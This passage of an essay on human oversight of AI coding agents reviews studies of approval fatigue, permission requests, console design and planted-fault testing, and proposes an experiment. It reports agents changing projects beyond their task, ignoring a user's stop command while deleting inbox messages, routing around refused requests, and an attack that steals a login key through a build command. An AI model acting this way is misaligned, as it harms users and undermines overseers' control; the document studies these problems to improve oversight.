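| Bundle with screenshots | AgentCraft | Shows results, and also shortens the final review |

Features that show an agent's state, such as the mana bar, can give an overseer evidence she would otherwise lack, even if their names are playful. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers, one of whom had noticed that agents began doing things they hadn't been asked to do after 30 minutes to an hour. For *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents that had damaged or leaked files, or were able to. In 28 of these reports, the user's instructions had dropped out of the context window during a long session. A nearly full bar is therefore a reason to check whether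 the agent still has its instructions.

Tide Commander's display can miss changes, though, because it relies on what each agent's program outputs. If a command changes a file without reporting it, the agent's character on the battlefield may show nothing unusual. Separately comparing the files before and after would be more reliable, and Tide Commander also offers this.

Screenshots have a similar weakness. A reviewer can see from one that a button is in the right place, but not whether the agent copied a password while building the page. Containers limit the damage agents can do elsewhere on the computer, and Salomon relies on this when he lets agents work unwatched. But Zhong and colleagues found that agents confined this way could still delete files they were allowed to change or leak passwords they could access.

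### What one click approves

Zhong and colleagues reproduce one of Codex's approval requests alongside its actual effect. The user had asked the agent to replace the word "hello" in a file just outside the project folder. Codex asked to run a one-line script that checked whether the file existed, made the replacement and searched for the result. The script changed only one word, but a user would have had to be able to read it to know that.

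The user could also answer yes and tell Codex not to ask again about that editing command. This would approve the one-word change and, in advance, later edits that the user has not seen.

Other requests omit different information. The table compares this one with requests to build a project (turn its code into a working program) and to carry out a plan.

| | Edit a file | Build a project | Carry out a plan |
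|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent asks | To run a short script | To run a standard command | To start work on several steps |
| What the person sees | Dense code | A brief, familiar command | A description in ordinary language |
| What she would need to know | Which file will change, how, and whether she can undo it | What the project's code, and any outside code it uses, will do | Whether the steps suit her goal and what actions they will require |
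| What her click commits her to | One edit, or many later ones if she chooses "don't ask again" | Anything that code does with her access rights | Work whose details the agent has yet to decide |

The build request is the hardest to judge. Zhong and colleagues describe a project that uses outside code an attacker has planted. When the agent builds the project, that code secretly reads the key the user needs to log in to other computers. The request shows only the ordinary build command, so the overseer won't find the evidence she needs however long she looks. In the drift-diffusion model, v is close to zero, so a more cautious threshold makes her decision slower but barely more accurate.

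Plans are easier to read, but approving a plan is different from checking the work. Several developers in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study judged an agent's work largely by its plan, and one said they had no interest in anything the agent did in between. This saves a lot of reading, but it assumes that the agent follows the plan.

Approval can also cover more than the person intended. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a developer describes giving an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project. The agent also changed other projects, which was within its permissions but beyond the task.

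The effect of a refusal is just as unclear. Another of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several requests from Codex, which eventually stopped asking and continued with a different approach. The developer couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. An overseer who clicks "deny" may mean "don't use this command" or "don't do this at all", and a yes-or-no prompt doesn't record which.

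### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the loss of care that sets in as people answer one request after another. The most direct evidence is in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. That figure alone doesn't show carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless.

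Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of its permission requests, so they don't approve everything by reflex. But the gap doesn't measure how much more carefully they read plans. A plan gives people more to disagree with, and they may reject it because they want a different design.

Anthropic therefore tested people with planted dangerous commands, much as airports test screeners with planted pictures of bombs. It paid 1,053 professional testers to work on a coding task in a test environment and, in one permission request per session, replaced the real command with a clearly dangerous one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

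That detection rate is very low. Knowing they were being evaluated may have made the testers more careful, but they weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose. The drop in detection over a session may reflect the prevalence effect rather than tiredness. Anthropic doesn't explain how it chose when to show the dangerous command, so the testers who saw it late may also have differed from those who saw it early.

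An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published the experiment to explain why it was making this check the default for most individual and team users in August 2026, so it had an interest in the result. The comparison also gives only hits and leaves out false alarms. Even so, a gap of 75 percentage points is hard to explain away, and the check has changed the overseer's job, because far fewer routine requests now reach her. (Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.)

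People did better in a smaller experiment with plainer requests. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks and seven, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond them. Every request described the action in ordinary language.

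Yan compared three ways of granting permission. The first group approved or refused every action. In the second group, an AI model approved eight actions and sent the other ten to the participant. The third group first set rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something, by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never".

| | Ask about every action | Model filters requests | Person sets rules first |
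|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of requests | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Approval rate when asked about an unrequested action | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

People who decided on every action spent an average of 7.9 seconds on each. They blocked 59.6% of the unrequested actions and only 5.9% of the necessary ones, which gives a d′ of roughly 1.8. They could tell the two kinds apart fairly well but leaned towards allowing. With the same d′ but no bias towards allowing, they would have blocked about 82% of the unrequested actions and 18% of the necessary ones.

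Not all of the approvals were mistakes. Thirty of the 34 people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many users would welcome. Excluding that call lowers the approval rate for unrequested actions from 40% to 32%.

The people who set rules did worst, mainly because they rarely decided in advance what to allow or block. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Setting rules may have made them feel protected, but Yan did not test this. Yan also recruited some of this group later, without random assignment, so the difference between groups is less certain than in a fully randomised experiment.

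Yan's participants blocked a much larger share than Anthropic's testers, but they had an easier job. More than a third of the actions they saw were unrequested, they had nothing else to do, and 18 requests are too few to cause much fatigue. The difference is consistent with people catching more when requests are readable and problems are common, but the experiments differ in too many ways to say how much each factor helped. The difference also doesn't show that people outside the software industry are better overseers.

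### Careful with code, less careful with actions

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers on how often they approved seven kinds of agent action without close review. The share who often did so ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside services, and 64% often approved at least one kind without close review.

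Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers. Wu and colleagues conclude that careful code review doesn't necessarily extend to actions. The 61% figure supports this, but careful reviewers could still be considerably less likely than others to approve actions this way. If the rate among other developers is 67%, the uncertainty in the estimate allows a rate of about 45% to 74% among careful reviewers.

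A developer can review an agent's finished code at leisure, but a request to approve an action interrupts other work and requires the developer to predict what the action will do. Some actions also leave no trace in the code, so an agent that reads a password file and sends it elsewhere may still produce a flawless program.

Developers who knew about the dangers weren't more careful. Of those who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents, 70% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The difference remained when Wu and colleagues accounted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users might both hear of more problems and approve more freely.

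Wu and colleagues point out that approving a request without close review isn't always a mistake. A request to read a harmless file needs little thought. Salerno and colleagues, who interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115, found that many take more care with some requests than others. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 76.6% said they looked more closely when an agent wanted to write or delete something or gain higher access rights. Only 47.7% said they read requests carefully, while 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

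Saving attention for risky requests works when the risk is visible, as when an agent asks to delete a folder, but not when a familiar build command runs an attacker's code. Time pressure can also override the habit. One interviewee with three hours to deliver some work told Salerno and colleagues, "I'm not going to read anything".

Both surveys rely on self-reports. Respondents may have forgotten how they answered hundreds of small requests, or wanted to appear careful, in which case the true rates of skimming would be higher than reported.

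### Approval in 290 reports of file damage

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 reports that show what can happen after a bad approval or no approval. The reports cover February 2024 to March 2026 and come from software bug trackers, forums, social media, blogs and a vulnerability database. Of these, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 demonstrate an attack, and the rest describe a weakness without showing damage. In the cases where recovery was known, 40% involved data or secrets that users could not fully recover.

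User review was a factor in 105 reports. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request did not give enough information for a sound decision (some reports fall into both groups). The AI model was a factor in 168 reports, and the program that carries out its commands in 218.

We can't judge from these counts how dangerous automatic approval is without knowing how many sessions ran with and without it, and how many of each ended in damage. If most users had it on, 80 reports might be fewer than expected. People are more likely to post about a wiped disk than about a minor loss, and they may prefer to blame the product rather than their own settings.

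The 31 uninformative requests are more useful to a designer because they show that some harm got past reviewers who could not have made an informed choice from what was on the screen. Telling these reviewers to concentrate would have done little good. The two groups may also be linked, since people who get many requests they can't understand have good reason to turn requests off.

### What experienced users do instead

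Experienced users seem to oversee agents differently from new ones. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's analysis of how people use Claude Code, found that new users fully auto-approve its actions in about 20% of sessions, and that this share grows with experience. But experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

On a favourable reading, experienced users have stopped checking every step and instead watch for signs of trouble. This could be better oversight, because they save their attention for the steps that need it. This reading fits Wu and colleagues' finding that 57% of developers watch an agent's output and step in when necessary.

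The sceptical reading is that users who no longer approve each action have mostly given up checking. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* emphasises that they "don't intervene much more often". Four extra interruptions per 100 turns is a small increase next to all the approvals they no longer give. Some of that increase may also reflect a change of method, because a user who sees every request can stop an agent by refusing one, while a user on automatic approval has to interrupt.

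The increase in interruptions is also weak evidence that users are preventing harm. When Wu and colleagues asked developers why they stepped in, the most common reason, chosen by 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction. Only 34% chose a risky or destructive command. Experienced users may interrupt more because they are better at getting the program they want, without being any better at spotting a leaked password.

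An interruption can also come too late. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent started deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to. Stopping an agent works best when its actions are slow or easy to undo.

Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviews give further reason for doubt, because the developers they spoke to set limits for agents, planned with them and reviewed the results, but rarely watched them work. The researchers suggest this was because the developers gave agents small, quick tasks. The interviews took place in the summer of 2025, mostly with employees of one company. Agents have since taken on much longer jobs, for which skipping the monitoring would matter more.

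I expect each reading is true of some users, but the averages can't separate them. Anthropic notes that Claude Code asked users to approve each action by default at the time, so part of the trend may be users changing a setting they disliked. The best test would be to plant the same harmful action in sessions where users approve each step and in sessions where they watch and interrupt, then compare how often each group stops it in time.

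### Game-like and plain consoles

None of these studies compares a game-like agent console with a plain one, and neither Salomon nor Alcala reports such a comparison. The evidence of hasty approval comes from ordinary text requests and simple buttons, so a map, a quick key or a battlefield can't be its root cause.

Whether game-style consoles make people worse at approving agents' actions can only be inferred. The best-supported concern is the number of requests. Anthropic's testers were missing about 95% of dangerous commands by the time they reached 50 requests. If each agent sends a request every five minutes, an overseer with one agent reaches 50 in just over four hours, while an overseer with ten agents reaches it in 25 minutes. But the testers may have tired because of the time spent rather than the number of requests, and no one has checked whether people switching between agents follow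 the same pattern.

The claim that a quick key makes people read less is also an inference. The key could just as well free up time for reading. The keyboard shortcuts on CoSTAR's console, for example, removed clicking and typing. The effect depends largely on whether overseers use the saved time to look longer or to add agents, and Salomon says he added agents. He also hopes that skills from strategy games will carry over, but the drone experiments did not settle whether gamers follow software only when it deserves trust.

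Game-like displays could plausibly improve oversight. The usual alternative is several windows of text, which Belshaw found scrolled "so quickly that it's a bit off-putting". In Zhong and colleagues' reports, 42% of the damage with a known location was outside the project folder. A map might help an overseer notice an agent leaving its project, provided the display detected the move before the damage was done.

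Tide Commander would be a convenient testbed because users can switch between a three-dimensional battlefield, a two-dimensional version with the same features, and a dashboard of status cards. Researchers could plant the same harmful requests in each view and compare reading times, misses and false alarms.

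## Designing consoles and feedback for people who oversee AI agents

Companies are already deciding how people will oversee AI agents, although nobody has compared a game-like console with a plain one. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to build high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, stop them and stay aware of automation bias. The start dates for high-risk systems have been postponed to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). For now, designers have to rely on experiments with related tasks, such as deciding whether to accept an AI's answer. Those experiments support some design choices much better than others.

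### Fast navigation and slow approval

Keyboard shortcuts can help an overseer move to the next request or answer it. Faster navigation carries little risk, because she learns nothing about a request while looking for it, but faster approval can do lasting harm when an action can't be undone. A console can therefore make navigation fast everywhere and slow down only the approval of irreversible actions.

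A short forced wait seems to help. In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025), people answered 30 science questions with a simulated AI assistant that was right about 71% of the time. They chose an answer, saw the assistant's, and then made a final choice. After each question they learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the assistant out of 10. In one version, whenever their trust was above 8, they had to wait ten seconds after seeing the assistant's answer before making their final choice. With this wait, they switched less often from a correct answer to the assistant's wrong one.

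Each version had only 30 people, and an overseer rarely learns the correct answer after every decision. The console would also have to estimate how much she trusts the agent. Srinivasan and Thomason's best estimate of trust from people's behaviour correlated only moderately with the real ratings (0.51). It is easier to establish whether an action can be undone, so that is a more practical trigger for a wait, but they did not test it.

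Waits should probably be rare. In another of their experiments, the assistant gave reasons why its answer might be wrong. The reasons helped more when they appeared only when trust was high than when they always appeared, perhaps because people stop reading a warning they see every time.

The wait should apply only to approval, so that the overseer can still refuse an action or pause an agent at once. Refusing should also take no more effort than approving. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI and were less likely to correct wrong ones when doing so took extra effort. This is good evidence against hiding "refuse" in a menu. The evidence for the wait is weaker because it comes from a quiz.

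### Fewer and more informative requests

If a console requires approval for every action, many users will find a way to avoid the requests. Anthropic reports that by June 2026 about 48% of people using Claude Code from the command line had set a rule broad enough to let almost any command run without approval. A filter that sends only the riskier requests to a person may be safer than such broad rules.

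Anthropic also examined sessions that its safety system had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions where people approved actions themselves, compared with 2.4% of those where the automated check approved them. An AI model graded the harm. Nobody assigned people to either method, so the sessions may have differed in other ways.

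The main drawback of a filter is that people may stop looking for what it misses. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students monitored gauges and a map while doing a tracking task. Half had an automated aid that announced events needing a response. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events, and students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it.

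The aid still improved performance overall, from 83.7 correct responses out of 100 to 88.7. Its users underestimated it, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. Evidently, knowing that an aid is fallible doesn't make people check for its failures.

This appears to be the experiment that Cummings summarised by saying that 39 of 40 people followed incorrect advice. The results in the full report are less extreme. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and all but one student followed at least one of them, but the average was 3.92 and only 23% of students followed all six.

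Sending people fewer requests does not by itself make them more careful. In Yan's experiment, people who received requests after a model had filtered them spent 12 seconds on each, about 50% longer than people who decided on every action, but they didn't block more of the unrequested actions. The filter had removed only harmless requests, so the remaining ones may have been harder to judge. Still, extra time helps little if the request lacks the information a person needs.

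A useful approval request describes what will change, where, and how to reverse it. Salerno and colleagues recommend showing whether an action can be rolled back, asking for extra confirmation when it can't, and letting people specify whether they are refusing one action or the whole approach. They warn against treating repeated approval as a lasting preference, because a console that learned from a tired person's clicks would show her fewer and fewer requests.

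More detail can make an approval request worse. In one survey, 42.1% of practitioners said they sometimes skip or cut short their review of an agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. The request should put the action's effect first and the full command underneath for anyone who wants it. This advice comes from interviews and a survey, and whether such requests help people catch more harmful actions is still untested.

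Some information is better left off the console. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) found that showing people an AI's recommendation made them more inclined to give a positive answer without changing their overall performance. Knowing more about the task helped them tell cases apart but didn't protect them from this shift. A label such as "recommended: allow" could therefore make an overseer more permissive without changing her measured accuracy.

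Showing an agent's record of success may make overseers more likely to rely on it, even when it is wrong. *Engaging with AI* (2025) reports that people who saw an AI's past performance still tended to follow its incorrect advice, and suggests that the display probably increased their reliance. Some strategy games give a veteran's badge to units that win battles. On an approval screen, such a badge would draw the overseer's attention to the agent's past when they need to judge what it is about to do.

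### Thinking before accepting an answer

People sometimes accept a machine's answer because they never form their own view. Designers try to prevent this with cognitive forcing functions, which make people stop and think before they can accept one.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways of presenting an AI's suggestions with 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals and tried to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. Some had to choose before they saw the AI's suggestion, some saw it only if they asked, and some had to wait 30 seconds for it. Taken together, these groups followed fewer wrong suggestions than people who saw the suggestion and an explanation straight away. But they still followed some when they would have done better alone.

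People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The designs also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than people who don't, though the second group may need the most help.

Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing functions failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations in judgments about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Choosing an answer before seeing the AI's doesn't prevent overreliance either. Everyone in Srinivasan and Thomason's experiments chose first, but when they worked with a real language model and trusted it highly, they still gave up 56.4% of their correct answers if the model's answer differed. Showing them a reason for the other answer reduced this to 42.4%.

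*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to agent oversight. In it, 214 people reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step. Before giving their final judgment, some people answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, some considered what would happen if a step changed, some did both and some did neither.

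People who considered assumptions accepted the fewest faulty plans, and people who considered "what if" questions accepted the most. The difference between these groups was statistically significant (p = .008), but neither differed significantly from people who answered no questions, so the experiment didn't establish that asking about assumptions is better than asking nothing. People nevertheless found the "what if" questions more helpful, so their preferences were a poor guide to what worked, as in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment.

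An overseer could think first by listing the files and services a task should involve before she opens the plan. The console would then highlight any step that involves anything not on her list. This would give her new evidence as well as a reason to think, but it would take about a minute per plan, and nobody has tested it. Given the mixed results, it makes sense only for plans that could do serious harm.

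### Answering for decisions

Another way to encourage care is to have people explain what they did. Cummings describes an experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) that used a simulated flight task. People who had to justify their strategies and results overlooked fewer problems that the automation had failed to report, followed fewer of its wrong instructions and performed better overall.

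*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a similar result from 52 students who did a simulated combat task with an automated aid. They made more identification errors when the aid was 60% reliable than when it was 80% reliable, but this difference disappeared among students who had to account for their performance.

By contrast, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found in *Automation Bias* that imposing accountability on professional pilots had no significant effect. Pilots who *felt* accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but this may be because careful pilots are more likely to feel accountable.

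These results are consistent if adding accountability mainly helps people who have little of it. Students in a laboratory have little at stake, while airline pilots answer for their flights every day. This explanation is untested, but if it is right, adding accountability should help a contractor who approves requests for an unfamiliar project more than an engineer who will have to repair the damage.

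An overseer who wrote a justification for every decision would have little time left to read the requests. Instead, a colleague could pick two of her decisions a day and ask her to explain them. The sample needs to include both approvals and refusals, because if only approvals led to questions, she could avoid being questioned by refusing sound actions.

Cummings adds that as few people as possible should share each decision, because people feel less responsible in a group. On a console, this means giving each agent one named overseer. The research she cites is about groups of people, and she acknowledges that how people share responsibility with a computer is poorly understood.

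### Scores, feedback and planted cases

A live score would probably count cleared requests, because nobody knows yet which approvals were mistakes. By the payoff formula, such a score encourages the overseer to allow more requests, so it is safer not to show one.

If managers do want a score, they should calculate it later and deduct points for each miss according to its harm. Anthropic's scale for grading sessions would be a starting point. It runs from 0 for a reversible change in the agent's own workspace, through 7 for damage such as deleting rows from a live database, to 10 for irreversible harm to a whole company. The scale ranks harms but doesn't measure how much worse one is than another. A 10 could easily be a thousand times as harmful as a 7, so a score that subtracted the grades would still penalize the worst mistakes too lightly.

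The reasoning about payoffs is sound, and the trading trials showed that points can make people act more. But no experiment has tested scores on people who oversee agents. Leaving out a score also has a drawback, because the job stays dull.

Feedback on whether a decision was right can help an overseer correct her habits, but telling her "correct" after every harmless approval teaches her to expect no faults. The console should report mistakes promptly, while she remembers what she saw, and summarise routine decisions later. When someone has to reverse an action she approved, the console could show her the original request again, though someone would have to trace the damage back to that decision. Clare's puzzling result with a delayed graph leaves it uncertain how prompt the feedback needs to be.

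Summaries could also report an overseer's calibration. If the console asks her to rate her confidence in one out of every ten decisions, it can later show her that, for example, 33 of the 40 actions she was 95% sure were sound actually were. This is informative only if someone checks those 40 actions instead of waiting for visible damage.

With planted cases, designers can check whether a reviewer judged correctly without waiting for real damage, because whoever wrote the case already knows the right answer. Threat image projection at airports uses the same idea. Anthropic's test did this safely by changing only the text of the request that the tester saw, so approving it never ran anything dangerous. Planted cases are the best-supported way to measure oversight, but the evidence that they improve it is weaker, and they can make people stop more actions that are sound.

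### Twenty agents and 60 requests an hour

Suppose one person oversees 20 coding agents that together make 60 requests an hour (the numbers are invented). She spends half of each hour on requests and the rest on setting goals and reviewing finished work. Her employer sorts the requests by how much harm they could do and whether they can be undone.

| | Can be undone | Cannot be undone |
|---|---|---|
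| **Little harm** | 44, such as editing a project file. The agent goes ahead and the console keeps a log. | 6, such as posting a routine comment on a public site. She approves or refuses with one key. |
| **Serious harm** | 7, such as changing a live service's settings. The console saves the old settings, and she answers with one key. | 3, such as deleting customer records. Approval is slow. |

An overseer has 30 minutes to answer 60 requests. If she needs 20 seconds to find each one, she has ten seconds left to read it. A shortcut key that cuts the search to two seconds gives her 28 seconds to read each request. Sorting the requests gives her much more time for each one that remains, because 44 no longer need an answer.

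| | Requests she answers | Time spent finding them | Time to read each one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original console | 60 | 20 minutes | 10 seconds |
| Quick key only | 60 | 2 minutes | 28 seconds |
| Sorting only | 16 | 5 minutes 20 seconds | 93 seconds |
| Both | 16 | 32 seconds | 111 seconds |

With both changes, she can spend five minutes spot-checking the 44 routine actions, four minutes on each of the three most serious requests, and 58 seconds on each of the other 13. A ten-second wait on each of the three most serious requests takes 30 seconds an hour. On the original console, the same wait on every request would have taken all ten minutes of her reading time.

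The sorting will make mistakes. Yan tested a program that used a language model to classify agents' tools from their descriptions. With a rule never to allow a certain kind of action, it let through 11% of the tools that should have been covered, even after referring uncertain cases to a person. It also interrupted people needlessly for 7% of the other tools. At those rates, one of the gravest requests would slip through about every three hours, and three routine ones an hour would reach her for no good reason. (Yan included many ambiguous tools on purpose, so a typical set might produce fewer errors.)

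A spot check can't undo an irreversible action, so the most harmful ones need a barrier that doesn't depend on how the program sorts actions. A container can block agents from customer records unless someone grants access for a particular task. When the program can't determine whether an action is reversible, it should treat it as irreversible.

The screen can borrow from strategy games. A map shows the supervisor's 20 agents and marks any that are working outside their project, and a keyboard shortcut brings up the most serious waiting request instead of the oldest. The request begins with its effect, such as "Delete 3,214 customer records from the live database", followed by "Last backup: six days ago" and the exact command. To approve it, she has to open a sample of the records and wait ten seconds. "Refuse this action", "refuse this approach" and "pause agent" work immediately. The screen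 shows no countdown, and the agent waits until she answers.

The console tells the overseer immediately whether she has caught or missed a planted case. At the end of the week, it reports her misses, false alarms and calibration, and she explains a sample of her decisions chosen by a colleague. Airport data suggest that 214 planted cases are needed to compare individuals. At two cases a day, that would take 107 working days, or about five months, so the results are better used to evaluate the console than to rank its users.

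The same arithmetic can limit how many agents she oversees:

number of agents = time for requests / (requests per agent × time per request)

On the original console, each agent makes three requests an hour. If the supervisor takes 20 seconds to find each request and a minute to read it, each agent takes up four of the 30 minutes she has each hour, so she can oversee seven agents, not 20. After sorting, each agent needs 0.8 answers an hour at an average of 94 seconds each, or about 75 seconds per agent. The 25 minutes left after spot checks are then just enough for 20 agents.

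This number is an upper limit, because it holds only if requests arrive evenly and she stays alert. No one seems to have measured how many coding agents one person can safely oversee. The employer should start with fewer, reduce the number if she catches fewer planted cases, and let agents queue when she is busy. Some agents will sit idle as a result, which some teams will find unacceptable for low-risk work.

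### An experiment on game-style consoles

A randomised experiment could test whether a game-style console makes people less careful. Experienced developers would oversee 20 agents for six weeks, on either a plain console or a game-style one. Researchers would record the agents' work beforehand and plant faults in the recordings, so that every developer saw the same faults. Each important request would need two recorded continuations, one for approval and one for refusal.

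The plain console would list agents and requests as text. The game-style console would add a map with animated figures, quick keys, a countdown, a live score and frequent alerts. Both would have to show the same information, because otherwise the benefit of extra information on the map could mask the harm done by the countdown. Researchers would divide gamers and non-gamers evenly between the two consoles so that gaming experience could not explain the result.

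Each person would encounter two planted faults a day, or 60 over 30 working days. Some would be obvious from the request, and others would be visible only if the person opened a file. Feedback would cover only some kinds of fault, to test whether people were learning to oversee agents or just to recognise the planted cases.

Researchers would measure four things:

- misses among the planted faults
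- false alarms among requests that experts had checked and found harmless
- time spent on each request, including whether people opened the relevant files
- calibration, from confidence ratings on one decision in ten

Suppose people on the plain console miss half the faults, and researchers want to detect a rise in the miss rate to 60%. If individual miss rates vary with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, 42 people per console would give an 80% chance of detecting the rise. With only one planted fault per person, as in Anthropic's test, they would need nearly 400 per console. Measuring each person repeatedly over weeks therefore requires far fewer people, and it also gives the novelty time to wear off and habits time to form.

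A second stage would test each component separately by adding it to the plain console. Five groups would each get one addition: the map and figures, the quick keys, the countdown, the score or the alerts. A sixth group would keep the plain console. With a stricter threshold to allow for the five comparisons, the trial would need about 63 people per group, nearly 380 in total. This would be expensive, but without it a company might remove a helpful map because of harm caused by the score.

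Comparing misses with false alarms would show whether people were becoming more inclined to approve actions or getting worse at telling harmful ones from harmless ones, and reading times would help explain why. If people worked faster with no change in errors or calibration, the speed would be a real gain.

For the first four weeks of each stage, everyone would oversee the same number of agents. In the last two weeks, they could choose how many to run. This would show whether people with quick keys use the time they save to read or to run more agents. If they added agents, slowing the keys would not solve the problem, and limiting the number of agents would be the better remedy.
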